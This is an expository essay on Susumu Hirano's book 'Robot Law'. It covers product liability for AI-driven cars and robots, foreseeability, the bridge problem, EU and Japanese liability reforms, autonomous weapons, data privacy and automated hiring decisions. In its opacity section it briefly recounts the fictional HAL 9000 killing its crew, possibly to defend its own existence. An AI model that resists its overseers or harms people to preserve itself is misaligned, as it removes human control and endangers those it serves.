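# Susumu Hirano's "Robot Law: Toward Coexistence of AI and Humans"

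## The book, its author and what it means by a robot

*Robot Law: Toward Coexistence of AI and Humans* (ロボット法 AIとヒトの共生にむけて) is a Japanese book about the legal problems raised by robots and the artificial intelligence that runs them. Its author, Susumu Hirano, is a professor at Chuo University in Tokyo who specializes in American tort law, which governs who pays for an injury. The publisher, Kobundo, describes the book as Japan's first introduction to robot law in its blurb, which is reprinted in the National Diet Library's catalogue entry for Hirano (2019), *ロボット法*.

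In *平野晋『ロボット法』*, a review by a doctoral student in human sciences at Osaka University, Ikeda (2021) explains that "robot law" is for now the name of a field of study, which asks how law applies, or should apply, to robots and their AI. There is no Robot Act, because robots have come to look like a serious matter for society too recently for anyone to have thought a statute through. By Ikeda's account, the book concentrates on the materials available to the field, which are court cases that involve robots and the principles and guidelines that various countries have drawn up.

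The book has come out in three editions. Hirano (2025), in *AI法案とAI制度研究会*, a set of slides on Japan's AI bill, lists them as the original of November 2017, an expanded edition (増補版) of October 2019 and a second expanded edition (増補第2版) of May 2024. Anyone following up a page reference has to be careful with the words "second edition". In English slides from early 2021, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications hosts as *AI's ELSI*, Hirano cites the 2019 book as the "2nd ed.", and so it is, counting from 2017. But the Japanese name of the 2024 book also contains the word "second". There it means the second of the expanded editions, which makes it the third version of the text. It is safest to go by the year. (Hirano also announced a reprint for March 2018, with a smiley, in slides on product liability for robots, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ロボットの製造物責任*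 (2018). A reprint is not an edition.)

Hirano worked in the car industry before turning to robots. Hirano (2025), *AI・ロボット法*, is the outline of a compulsory second-year course that uses the 2024 edition as its textbook. In it, Hirano describes joining the legal staff of Fuji Heavy Industries, the maker of Subaru cars, in 1984 and working on foreign contracts and foreign product liability suits until 1993. Product liability is the duty of a maker or seller to pay for harm caused by a defect in a product. From 1989 to 1991, Hirano took a break from this work to study American product liability law at Cornell Law School under James A. Henderson Jr., who later co-drafted the American restatement of that law. A restatement is an ordered summary of the rules courts apply. It binds nobody but carries great weight with judges. In the outline, Hirano connects these years directly to the classes on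 the book's fifth chapter.

Hirano has also long served on official committees. The first relevant to the book was the economy ministry's study group on robot policy in 2005 and 2006, more than a decade before the first edition. He later joined expert groups on AI at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Cabinet Office. In 2018 and 2019 he served on the AI expert group of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that was then preparing its principles for AI. The book's last chapter reports on the work of bodies like these, and Hirano contributed to some of the results it describes.

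### The plan of the book

The 2019 edition has 339 pages, with an introduction and seven chapters. In the introduction, Hirano argues that robot law is necessary. Chapter 1 explains Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and then covers the legal debate around them. Chapter 2 covers the origins and culture of robots, chapter 3 their definition and characteristics, and chapter 4 the various kinds of robot and the legal problems each brings. In the 2025 course, students debate the trolley problem, in which a vehicle has to hit one party or another, as part of the chapter 4 material. Chapter 5 is titled "The core of robot law", and Ikeda too thinks it is probably the most important. Chapter 6 is about what happens when robots have feelings. Chapter 7 covers the field's direction through the AI principles adopted in Japan and abroad.

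Most of these titles come from the 2025 course, so strictly they belong to the 2024 edition. But they fit Ikeda's description of the 2019 edition chapter by chapter, and the opening headings match those in the National Diet Library's entry. Hirano seems to have put whatever he added in 2024 inside the existing chapters.

It is harder to establish what the 2019 edition added without a contents list for the 2017 edition. A quotation about science fiction that Hirano places on page 46 of the first edition is on pages 48 and 49 of the second, so the front of the book hardly grew. Ikeda found in the 2019 edition a list of demands on developers, including respect for the rule of law and "transparency and responsible disclosure", that reads very much like the principles the OECD adopted in May 2019, which Hirano could not have reported in 2017. Most of the new material is therefore probably at the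 back, in the chapter on AI principles, though I am inferring this from a few pages.

### Why robots get a field of their own

Hirano's case for the field starts on page 9 of the 2017 edition with a remark by Asimov, taken from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War*. Asimov thought the saddest thing about life at present was that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom." Law is part of a society's wisdom, so on this view it lags behind science.

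That may well be true, but it would justify a law of gene editing just as well as a law of robots. In his 2018 slides, Hirano draws on the American law professor Ryan Calo for a reason specific to robots. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Calo compared robotics with the internet, the last technology to change society enough for lawyers to build a field around it. One difference that matters a great deal to lawyers is that robotics joins "the promiscuity of information with the capacity to do physical harm." Information is promiscuous in that people can copy it and send it anywhere at almost no cost. On the internet, it mostly harmed people's finances, privacy or reputations, but in a robot it can also injure them by moving a heavy object.

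Hirano draws the legal consequence in the slides. Information alone falls outside product liability law, which covers tangible goods. Once software is part of a car, a defect in the combined product can injure someone, and the maker has to answer for the injury. Hirano's example is a Jeep Cherokee that researchers hacked in 2015 to show that it could be done. (The slides cite a page of the book for Asimov but none for Calo, so the argument from Calo is certainly Hirano's and only probably the book's.)

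In a later article, *汎用AIのソフトローと〈法と文学〉* (2020), Hirano describes the purpose of the field more practically, as predicting future dangers, providing for them, and protecting people. Prediction has to come first and be fairly concrete, because people cannot design a precaution against a danger they cannot picture, and would not agree to pay for it even if they could. Hirano compares this to deflecting an asteroid, on which governments will not spend vast sums unless a collision with Earth looks likely. Hirano does not expect scientists to do the predicting. The article opens with a passage from the American judge Richard Posner, who observed that scientists want to advance knowledge more than they want to protect society from it.

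### Beginning with Asimov

This partly explains why a law book opens with science fiction. Asimov's three laws are rules that the robots in his stories must follow, and a flyer for the 2019 edition, Hosei University's *ロボット法*, prints them in full. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the first two.

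Asimov's Three Laws take a form that lawyers will recognise. They are short general rules in a strict order of priority, and the difficulty lies in applying them. It is unclear, for example, what counts as harm, or what a robot should do if every option, including doing nothing, hurts somebody. American law schools train students on this sort of question by inventing a case and asking how the rule applies to it. Hirano points out in the 2020 article that such a "hypo" is itself a small piece of fiction and serves the same purpose as a thought experiment in ethics. Asimov's robot stories can be read in the same way, as a long series of hypotheticals about the Three Laws.

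Another, plainer reason is that newcomers need to know the three laws, because people who write about robot law and machine ethics cite them all the time, as Hirano notes in the 2021 slides. Privacy lawyers use Orwell's Big Brother in the same way without objection.

Some people, mostly in business and AI development, objected to Hirano's use of fiction. One of their worries is fair, since a vivid film can frighten an audience far more than the real risk warrants. Hirano accepts that stories can prejudice people and suggests using a story only where it proves more than it prejudices. He borrows this limit from the American rule of evidence that lets a judge exclude material likely to inflame a jury. His version is stricter, because the American rule admits evidence unless the prejudice *substantially* outweighs its value. I expect Asimov's stories to pass more easily than *The Terminator*,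 because they are largely about well-meant rules going wrong.

### What counts as a robot

The book defines a robot in Chapter 3. Hirano's 2018 slides and 2020 article both use the word without repeating that definition, so its exact wording can't be given here. It would be a mistake to substitute an engineering definition, since Hirano may have considered and rejected it.

In the course outline, AI that learns from large amounts of data goes into autonomous robots, with the self-driving car (Hirano often writes "robot car") as the standard case. The robot is therefore a machine that acts on the output of its AI component. Hirano also uses broader examples, and one of the most frequent is HAL 9000 from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is a spaceship's computer and doesn't resemble a mechanical man. Hirano says in the 2020 article that AI has no settled definition, and refers to page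 114 of the 2019 edition for the usual division between narrow AI, built for a particular task, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

The 2018 slides include one more characteristic, from page 109 of the first edition. The public usually forms an idea of a product after it exists, but the idea of robots came first, from novels and films, and it influences what engineers build. The chapter on robot culture has some legal relevance because, under Japanese law, judges consider whether a product has the safety it "should ordinarily" have, and Hirano argues that what ordinary people expect of a robot will affect their decision.

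### Uncontrollability and opacity

Hirano uses "uncontrollability" (制御不可能性) for the danger that people cannot reliably direct or stop what an AI-driven machine does, whereas Asimov's Second Law assumes that robots obey orders. "Opacity" (不透明性) is the danger that people cannot find out why an AI system acted as it did. The 2020 article lists discrimination as a third danger, but Ikeda reports that the fifth chapter explains the core of robot law mainly through the first two.

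To illustrate uncontrollability, Hirano likes to use a scene near the start of *RoboCop* (1987). A company demonstrates its prototype guard robot to the board, and the robot malfunctions and shoots a young executive dead. Hirano uses the scene in teaching because it shows students why the problem is worth spending money on, whereas students who are only told that "AI lacks controllability" may memorise the phrase for the exam without understanding this.

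The clearest example of opacity is a real case from Hirano's 2025 slides, not from the book. The Houston school district rated its teachers with a commercial algorithm and got rid of some who scored worst. The vendor treated the workings as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recompute a score or check it for mistakes. A federal court found in 2017 that this raised a problem of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

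One of the two dangers can occur without the other. Houston could have stopped using its algorithm at any time, so the algorithm was not out of control. Its secrecy was also a commercial choice, which a court or legislature can undo. It is much harder to make a system transparent when its own makers don't understand it. HAL presents both dangers. It sets about killing the astronauts on board, who cannot simply order it to stop, and viewers still disagree about why. Hirano records three explanations: the crew had become an obstacle to the mission, HAL was defending its own life, or its orders contradicted each other.

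Hirano had encountered these two ideas in committee before the book came out. In April 2016 Japan presented eight draft principles for AI research, including transparency and controllability, to a meeting of G7 ministers. The book adds a question for the courts. American law generally makes people pay only for harm of a kind they could have foreseen. The 2018 slides cite pages 177–86 of the first edition on whether an accident is foreseeable at all when the AI driving the car is uncontrollable and opaque. A maker could argue that nobody could have predicted what the car did. The injured person could reply that such cars are known to be unpredictable and that the maker sold one anyway.

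## The 2017 edition on liability for harm caused by robots

In February 2018, three months after the first edition came out, Hirano gave a talk in Tokyo on product liability for robots. The slides, hosted by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, are the most detailed freely available guide to this part of the book. They cite the book directly on only a few points, including foreseeability, the bridge problem and how engineering progress changes what the public expects. The rest of the doctrine, most of it American, comes from the slides and may be presented differently in the book.

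### Why information has to become part of a machine

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm even if it was careful, unlike ordinary negligence law. It covers only tangible goods because of how the law defines a product. The American restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, and Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 defines it as manufactured or processed movable property.

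American courts mostly kept information out of product liability to protect free speech. Authors would publish less if they had to pay for every injury caused by a mistake in a book, however careful they had been. Some courts have made an exception for maps and navigational charts, reasoning that a wrong fact on a chart is much like a broken part. The restatement's drafters disliked even this exception and preferred to treat such mistakes as misrepresentation.

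The free speech argument is weak for code that steers a car, since nobody reads the code and it can injure people without persuading them of anything. But the reasoning in the slides doesn't depend on this point, because code that steers a car is part of the car. The maker also can't use a contract to avoid liability, because limits on liability for personal injury are void.

The American road safety agency traced 94 percent of crashes to human choice or error, so self-driving cars might prevent many of them. In the crashes that remain, there may be no driver to blame, and Hirano expects carmakers' share of liability to rise.

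### What makes a product defective

American law recognises three kinds of defect. In a manufacturing defect, one unit departs from its intended design, like a cracked bottle. In a design defect, every unit matches the design, but the design is unsafe. A warning defect is a failure to give instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Commentators expect self-driving cars to raise mainly the last two. This makes sense because a factory can install identical software in every car, including any flaws.

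Courts have two well-known tests for a design defect. The newer one requires a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer design that the maker could have adopted at acceptable cost. Judges compare this design with the actual one on the probability and size of the harm, and on price, durability, repair, looks and consumer choice. Following the American scholar David Owen, Hirano prefers to call this cost-benefit analysis, because the usual name, "risk-utility test", is less clear about what the court compares.

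An alternative design that would have saved this victim may still fail the test, because it has to make the product safer overall. Hirano's example is *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), in which a police officer's car slid into a steel pole. The officer argued for a stiffer body. But a stiff body absorbs less of the impact in other crashes, and the appeals court worried about a rule that pushed makers from one danger to another. The injured person also has to meet what James Henderson (Hirano's teacher at Cornell) and Aaron Twerski called the "dual requirement", by showing both that a safer design was available and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The safer version might lack the features people buy the product for.

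The older test, from the restatement of 1965, is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. It still works well in simple cases. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a passenger fell on a bus and blamed the lack of a handrail, and the California court thought a jury could judge this without an expert. But few jurors have comparable expectations about how a car's software should classify an object at night.

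Under the single definition in Japan's Act, a product is defective if it lacks the safety it "should ordinarily" have, given its nature, its foreseeable use and when it was delivered. When the Diet was considering the bill in June 1994, a member asked whose standpoint a judge should use to decide this. A government official answered that the standard was what ordinary people, including makers and consumers, expect.

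Hirano finds this vague, abstract and "primitive". Nottage (2007), in *Japan*, traces the Act to the European directive of 1985. Hirano's complaint is partly about timing, since Japan passed the Act in 1994, when the Americans had already spent two years replacing their own version of the old test. Hirano also wrote an English article on the subject, titled "Assault from the Kafkaesque Citadel of Oh'oka Sabaki". The title refers to Ōoka, an Edo-period magistrate whom legend credits with ingenious verdicts, which manufacturers would find hard to plan around.

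In practice the gap is smaller than the complaint makes it seem. Hirano acknowledges that Japanese courts and scholars use the three American categories anyway. He also thinks the courts do something like the comparison with an alternative design, though he marks this claim with "?!". Public expectations matter too. In 2012 the Osaka High Court considered consumers' awareness of konjac jelly when it found no defect in the product.

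### The hacked car

To compare the tests, Hirano applies each of them to a connected car that an attacker takes over and that then injures someone.

Under the alternative design test, the victim has to propose a design that would have stopped the attack, such as a car whose entertainment system has no path to the brakes. The maker can reply that this design would have cost too much or brought new dangers, such as making urgent safety updates harder to install. The victim has to show that the maker was unreasonable to reject the design, and hindsight isn't enough to prove that.

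Under the consumer expectations test, the question is whether people should expect a car to resist hacking. Hirano points out that the answer depends on public opinion, and probably on the state of engineering. That makes the test an unstable standard for security. After a year of well-publicised attacks, people might expect less of every car, and manufacturers would then benefit from having built insecure ones. The vague word "should" in the Japanese definition gives a judge some room to avoid this result.

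A few American courts have also found a product defective even without an alternative design, because it was so dangerous and useless that no sensible person would choose it. The restatement's example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets. Hirano doubts that anyone would sell a connected car that dangerous and useless.

All these routes depend on the victim being able to find out what went wrong. The malfunction doctrine covers cases where they can't. A court may infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely the result of other causes. The doctrine grew out of *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. For the car, Hirano would ask whether it was fairly new, whether similar cars had done the same thing, and whether the owner had kept up with maintenance and software updates. Hirano has also written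 a commentary on a Japanese case in which a military helicopter's engine lost power in normal use after proper maintenance, and the court did not insist on proof of a specific defect.

This doctrine should be a great help against opacity. It fits hacking less well, because the hacker is an obvious other cause. The victim would have to argue that the hacker got in only through a weakness in the car, which comes close to identifying a defect after all. (An owner whose car merely *could* be hacked is worse off still. In *Cahen v. Toyota* in 2015, a federal court in California found no evidence of actual harm and held that the owners had no standing to sue.)

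Product liability in the strict sense covers defects that existed when the product left the maker. Makers used to have trouble finding their customers after a sale, but a maker of connected cars knows where its products are and can send them repairs over the air. Hirano, following the American scholar Bryant Walker Smith, therefore expects such makers' duties after sale to widen. If a maker discovers a flaw in March and has not fixed it when an attacker uses it in June, that looks much worse than if nobody had known about the flaw.

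In Japan such a claim would probably fall under negligence. Yamada, Komori and colleagues (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe a series of deaths from gas water heaters that third parties had modified after delivery. The Product Liability Act didn't cover defects that arose later, but a court still held the manufacturer liable in tort. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) reports that a transport ministry study group concluded that hacked cars are the same as stolen cars when it comes to compensating victims. A government compensation programme pays for accidents in stolen cars, since the owner may not be at fault and the thief may be hard to find.

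### Can anyone foresee what the car will do?

Pages 177–86 of the 2017 edition discuss whether a maker can call an accident unforeseeable, which depends a good deal on how narrowly a court describes the accident. The slides include *Tieder v. Little*, a 1987 Florida case, as an example of how broadly a court can interpret foreseeability. Students were pushing a car to start it when it ran out of control and pinned a young woman against a brick wall, which collapsed on her. The court let the claim over the badly built wall go ahead, although nobody would have predicted that chain of events. Under the same approach, a maker need not foresee the exact mistake its software will make. It is enough that anyone can foresee that a self-driving car might hit a pedestrian.

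So uncontrollability seems a weak defence. Opacity is the bigger problem for the injured person, because someone who can't tell why the car swerved will struggle to propose a design that would have prevented it.

Partly automated cars add a difficulty because they rely on a human to take over. In the slides, Hirano mentions the May 2016 crash of a Tesla Model S, in which the system was only assisting the driver. Hirano suggests an emergency off switch as one possible safeguard and asks how a car should warn its driver. A switch helps only if the driver notices the danger in time, and a driver who trusts the system may have stopped watching.

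### The bridge problem

Sometimes the maker of a self-driving car has to decide whom it will put at risk even when it works perfectly. In the bridge problem, a self-driving car with one occupant meets a bus on a bridge. The car can protect its occupant by endangering the people on the bus, or steer into the rail to save them and endanger its occupant. Hirano published on this variant of the trolley problem in 2016, and according to the slides, the book also discusses it.

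American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Under it, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 20 people are on the bus. If the car brakes in its lane, each of them has a 5 percent chance of dying and the car's occupant has a 10 percent chance. If it steers into the rail, the people on the bus are safe, but the occupant has a 60 percent chance of dying. The burden of the precaution, steering into the rail, is the added risk to the occupant, so B = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 expected deaths. The expected harm it would prevent is PL = 0.05 × 20 = 1 death. B is less than PL, so a maker who programmed the car to brake was negligent. With only eight people on the bus, PL falls to 0.4,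 which is less than B, and the same program is acceptable.

Hirano reports that the American scholar Mark Geistfeld concluded in 2017 that a design that saves the occupant but harms many bystanders can breach the maker's duty of care to the bystanders. Geistfeld compares this to the danger that heavy SUVs pose to people in small cars. Hirano calls the reasoning utilitarian because it adds up harms regardless of who suffers them.

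One could object, using Henderson and Twerski's dual requirement, that the altruistic design may not be a reasonable alternative, because a car that will kill its owner to save strangers lacks a feature most buyers want very much. But this argument is much weaker against the passengers on the bus, who didn't choose the car, than against a buyer.

A better objection is that the car may be wrong about the bus. Suppose that for every real emergency on a bridge, the software makes one error, mistaking a harmless lorry for a bus in its path and steering into the rail, with the same 60 percent chance of killing the occupant. Then B rises from 0.5 to 1.1 and exceeds PL, and the maker should program the car to brake. Geistfeld's conclusion can still hold in principle, because the formula can include mistakes. But nobody can say which design is negligent without knowing how often the software errs,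 and the usual version of the bridge problem omits that information.

### The European Parliament's proposal of 2020

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a new liability regime for AI. Operators of high-risk systems would pay for the harm those systems caused, whether or not anyone was at fault. Operators of other AI would remain liable for fault, but would have to prove they had been careful. The Parliament's reasons included the difficulty of proving a case when a machine is opaque, depends on data, acts autonomously and changes through over-the-air updates.

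Hirano discussed the proposal in early 2021, after both the 2017 and 2019 editions, in English slides hosted by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. He thinks the rule for high-risk AI is closer to American liability for abnormally dangerous activities than to product liability. Product liability requires a defect, and for designs and warnings it depends on whether the maker behaved reasonably. Under liability for abnormally dangerous activities, someone who demolishes a building with dynamite in a residential area has to pay for the damage no matter how well they did it.

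Fault liability and strict liability also affect behaviour differently. If both sides can prevent an accident, as with a cup of hot coffee, fault liability encourages whoever can avoid the harm most easily to take care. With dynamite, the neighbours can do very little to prevent an accident, and strict liability discourages people from using it there at all. On Hirano's reading, the Parliament was proposing to discourage high-risk AI itself.

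The comparison is helpful but may stop applying once self-driving cars become widespread, because under the American restatement an activity counts as abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common use.

Hirano had doubts about the proposal because binding law might deter useful work, industry might not have agreed to it, and around a dozen countries seemed to disagree. He also objected that the report rested on hypotheses and not on real AI cases. This is a little surprising, since he argues that lawyers should predict dangers before they arrive, but he can consistently use imagined cases to warn of dangers and still want real evidence before a law is passed.

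Another doubt was about lawsuits in general, which are expensive and may put the blame on the wrong person. Hirano suggested that something like New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault, might be better. This would deal with opacity, because injured people would no longer need to explain how the machine worked. It would also remove much of the pressure that lawsuits put on makers, unless the fund charged makers of dangerous machines more. The slides end with a Japanese law that partly resembles the Parliament's approach. A person who operates a car for their own benefit must pay for the injuries it causes unless they can prove that they and the driver took care, that someone else was at fault and that the car had no defect.

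### Liability in late 2026

In April 2026 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published guidance on civil liability for AI, *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*. In it, the ministry's experts apply existing law to hypothetical cases. The guidance creates no new rules and doesn't bind the courts, but several of the experts' answers are directly relevant to the problems Hirano raises.

They divide the AI systems that businesses use into those that assist a human decision and those that people rely on in place of one. Users must check the output of the first kind. For the second, they draw on Supreme Court cases about unauthorised cash machine withdrawals, in which the question was whether the bank had set up and run the whole system with care. A business may rely on an AI in place of human judgement if the AI does something people couldn't practically do themselves and is at least as safe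 as an ordinary worker. The business must then build and run the process properly, but it need not catch every mistake. This is a sensible answer to uncontrollability because people are required to control only what they can.

The main example for makers is a warehouse robot that hits a worker. The experts considered comparing its accident rate with the rate before robots, or its behaviour with a forklift driver's, but found neither enough alone. They settled on asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the accident. Hirano had criticised the Japanese standard for lacking this test, so the guidance looks like a partial success for his view, though judges would still have to accept it.

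A bug that disables the robot's protective stop would probably be a design defect. Dirty sensors probably wouldn't be one if the user ignored clear instructions to keep them clean and the robot had some means of detecting the problem. A camera's failure to recognise a worker with an unusual outline who suddenly stepped in front of the robot usually wouldn't be a defect either, if the protective stop worked.

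The experts disagreed about bugs introduced by an update after delivery. Some would count such a bug as a defect only if the robot already had a problem at delivery that made the update necessary. Others would judge the robot as of its last update, because both parties expected updates from the start. The second view seems more realistic, and it would bring much of the post-sale duty Hirano describes within product liability.

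Opacity still makes it hard for victims to prove their case. According to the guidance, a court can infer a defect if a product behaves abnormally in normal use and causes injury. But an autonomous robot behaves in so many ways that a victim may be unable to show which of them are abnormal. Causation can be hard to prove even when the defect is known. In an example the guidance takes from Geistfeld, a car crashes three times in 10,000 trips, and a flaw in its operating system causes one of the three on average. No single victim can prove that the flaw caused their crash. Courts faced a similar problem with Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning. In 1994 the Osaka District Court awarded some plaintiffs between 15 and 40 percent of a base sum, according to the probability that they had the disease. The experts expect this solution to apply only rarely to AI.

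Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products, eases the burden of proof and widens the duty to disclose evidence. The revised directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date a day earlier. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

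In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive on the same day as the product liability directive. According to Tsuneo Matsumoto's slides for Japan's Consumer Commission (Cabinet Office website, 2025), the product liability directive would cover accidents, and the AI liability directive would cover fault in matters such as discriminatory selection by AI. The Commission withdrew the AI liability proposal in 2025, and the strict liability that the Parliament had proposed for operators of high-risk AI never became law.

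Japan's Product Liability Act still doesn't cover software on its own. The Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, has been hearing evidence about reform, and the hearings were still going on in June 2026. Its *消費者委員会（第477回）議事次第* (2025) lists a practising lawyer's presentation on why the Act needs amending. Yamada and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether Japan will follow the EU in covering software developers or defects that arise after delivery.

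## Weapons, privacy, automated decisions and robot minds

Autonomous weapons can choose a target and attack it without a further human order. Product liability deals with machines that hurt people by accident, but these weapons hurt people when they work properly, so the dispute is about whether armies should use them at all.

### Weapons

Hirano reports this dispute on pages 76 and 77 of the 2019 edition. International human rights groups argue for a ban, sometimes using *The Terminator* and similar films, and supporters of the weapons complain about the films. That exchange doesn't settle much, and Hirano has since used material with better arguments.

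Many of them concern how much a person still has to do. Hirano explains the usual terms on page 84 of the same edition. A human "in the loop" takes every decision, a human "on the loop" can stop a machine that acts by default, and when the human is "out of the loop", the machine decides alone.

In a 2023 talk, Hirano quoted an ethical argument against leaving humans out of decisions to kill, from the American lawyer Charles Trumbull's article *Autonomous Weapons* (2020). The argument is that how people die matters, as well as whether they die. If no human intended a particular death, nobody can be held to account and there is no way to judge whether the killing was just. The article's subtitle, *How Existing Law Can Regulate Future Weapons*, summarizes the case against a ban. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, and on this view governments can apply them to new weapons as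 they have to old ones.

A human in the loop doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In the March 2024 article *Algorithm Aversion or Automation Bias in AI Hiring*, Hirano uses military incidents to explain why. In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The operators had too little training to doubt the system. They fired without checking and killed both of the jet's crew members.

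Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, doubted his system in 1983 when it reported five incoming American missiles. The rules required him to go by the computer, but with only minutes to decide, he reported a malfunction. He had heard that a real American attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed none. The satellite had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

Petrov was right because he knew things that were not in the alarm. In his March 2025 slides, Hirano makes this a general objection to machine judgement, with two examples from Trumbull. A machine may have to decide whether an old man with an AK-47 in a conflict zone is a fighter, or whether a pickup truck there is a military vehicle. A camera can recognise the rifle, but whether the man is guarding his goats or preparing an ambush depends on local facts that may not exist as data.

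This objection is very serious for a machine that patrols a village, but less so for one that only shoots down missiles, since missiles have no civilian use. Even so, the Patriot crew mistook an aircraft for a missile.

In November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty. Even a binding rule that a human must approve each attack would do little if the human approved whatever appeared on the screen.

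### Driving data

A connected car collects information about the people in it even when nothing goes wrong. Its location history can reveal where they live and work and which clinic they visit. A household robot with a camera could collect much more.

Hirano wrote about cars two years before the book, in an article whose title translates as "The Privacy of Driving Data, Product Liability and the Driver's Discretion". The Institute of Intellectual Property (知的財産研究所, 2015) published it in a special feature on the Japanese car industry. It's easy to see how the three subjects conflict, though his conclusions aren't clear from the title.

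After a crash, the driver may need the car's records to prove that it malfunctioned, and the maker may need them to prove that the driver pressed the wrong pedal. According to Hirano's 2025 course outline, the book discusses a case of sudden acceleration in a Toyota. Recording more makes such disputes easier to resolve but gives drivers less privacy. It may also give them less discretion. Someone who briefly speeds to get clear of a swerving lorry may be driving safely, but a log of speeds will show the offence without the reason for it.

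Companies can also use harmless-looking data to draw conclusions about people. In the 2024 article, Hirano cites an example from Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. An insurer might find that people with addresses like "4A" or "20C" have more accidents, and raise their premiums without asking why. These people will feel punished for something they didn't do. A law that protected only secret information would not help them, because addresses are rarely secret.

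Police use a version of this practice called predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime. The 2019 edition covers it on pages 94–98. Hirano adds in 2024 that investigators may look for evidence that fits the forecast and neglect other evidence.

### Decisions about people

By 2023, Hirano was concentrating on software that judges people, especially in hiring. Opacity matters much more than uncontrollability there, because rejected applicants cannot find out why the program rejected them. In the 2025 slides, Hirano groups opacity with inaccuracy and a lack of accountability.

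The three faults are hard to separate in practice. Hiring software often looks for correlations between the traits of existing staff and their success. One such program ranked being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school as the best signs of a good employee. In the 2023 talk, Hirano also described a video game in which applicants play a waiter and read customers' faces to decide whom to serve first. The game's makers say it can help predict performance in jobs from McDonald's to medicine and investment banking, but no independent study supports this. If the vendor also keeps its method secret, nobody else can test whether the correlations are meaningful.

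The two main court cases Hirano discusses involve governments, which must follow constitutional rules that most private employers do not. The Houston teachers who lost their jobs after low scores from a secret algorithm, EVAAS, went to court with their union to stop the school district from using it. Under American law, a teacher's job can be property that the government may not take without fair procedure. The court had to decide whether using scores that the teachers could not recalculate met that standard. The judge wrote that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores and so risked losing their jobs by mistake.

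In one of the 2025 slides, Hirano describes this as a ruling that the practice was unconstitutional. That slightly overstates the decision, because his own course outline lists it as interim and the two sides settled in 2017.

In Michigan, a system called MiDAS decided automatically whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud, and 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. Some of the accused sued the agency staff who supervised and used the system. American officials generally have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the appeals court agreed with the lower court that the complaint described such a violation of due process, so the claim could continue. This too was an interim ruling, and the court didn't find anyone liable.

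The cases call for different remedies. The Houston teachers complained that they couldn't check their scores, so the ruling didn't depend on showing that the scores were wrong. Disclosure would have largely answered their complaint. In Michigan, disclosure alone would have left people to fight false accusations one at a time. The agency also needed to test the system before using it to accuse anybody.

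### Why a human check may not be enough

Employers and agencies often answer such criticism by promising that a person will make the final decision. Hirano's 2023 talk largely criticizes this promise. People tend to trust automated answers too much, which is called automation bias. The American law professor Danielle Citron reported in 2008 that people rely on such answers even when they suspect a malfunction. They may also lose the skills needed to catch a mistake.

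Another reason, which Hirano gives in the 2024 article, is anchoring. People who have seen a number tend to give answers close to it, even if it is irrelevant. A recruiter who sees a low score before reading an application may therefore agree with it without meaning to. Time pressure makes this worse, since a recruiter who has to confirm 500 rejections in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each.

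Hirano relies most on Ben Green, who reviewed policies on human oversight in 2022 and concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Green also thought the policies could do harm by making a flawed system look safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto junior staff. Hirano concludes, as a lawyer, that "a human makes the final decision" is an allegation, and that whoever makes it has to prove that the human check works.

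In the 2024 article, Hirano says that before an employer replaced human judgement with AI, he would want proof that includes independent audits with published results, plain explanations of the system's reasoning and data, and a chance for outside researchers to confirm that it is more accurate than people. He would want much less proof for a machine that sorts cucumbers. He suggests that human reviewers be trained and required to give reasons for their decisions, and that "the machine told me so" should not count as a reason.

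Hirano also thinks hiring is often unsuited to AI. American lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Software is good at applying rules, but hiring often calls for a standard. A program that rejects everyone with a long career gap will reject a capable woman who took time off to raise children, even though a human reader might understand the gap.

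One of Hirano's examples of a standard comes from baseball. In 2024 Shohei Ohtani became the first player to hit 50 home runs and steal 50 bases in a major league season. The pitcher then took longer than the permitted 15 seconds to throw to the next batter, and the umpire let it pass, though a machine would have called the violation.

Even an accurate program might offend human dignity. In the 2023 talk, Hirano took Trumbull's passage about killing by machine and replaced killing with rejecting job applicants. The demand for someone who can answer for the decision applies in both cases, though the stakes are far lower in hiring because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. Hirano also cites a 2021 survey experiment by Yamashita and colleagues, in which people were more likely to feel that an interview had properly assessed their individuality if only humans conducted it.

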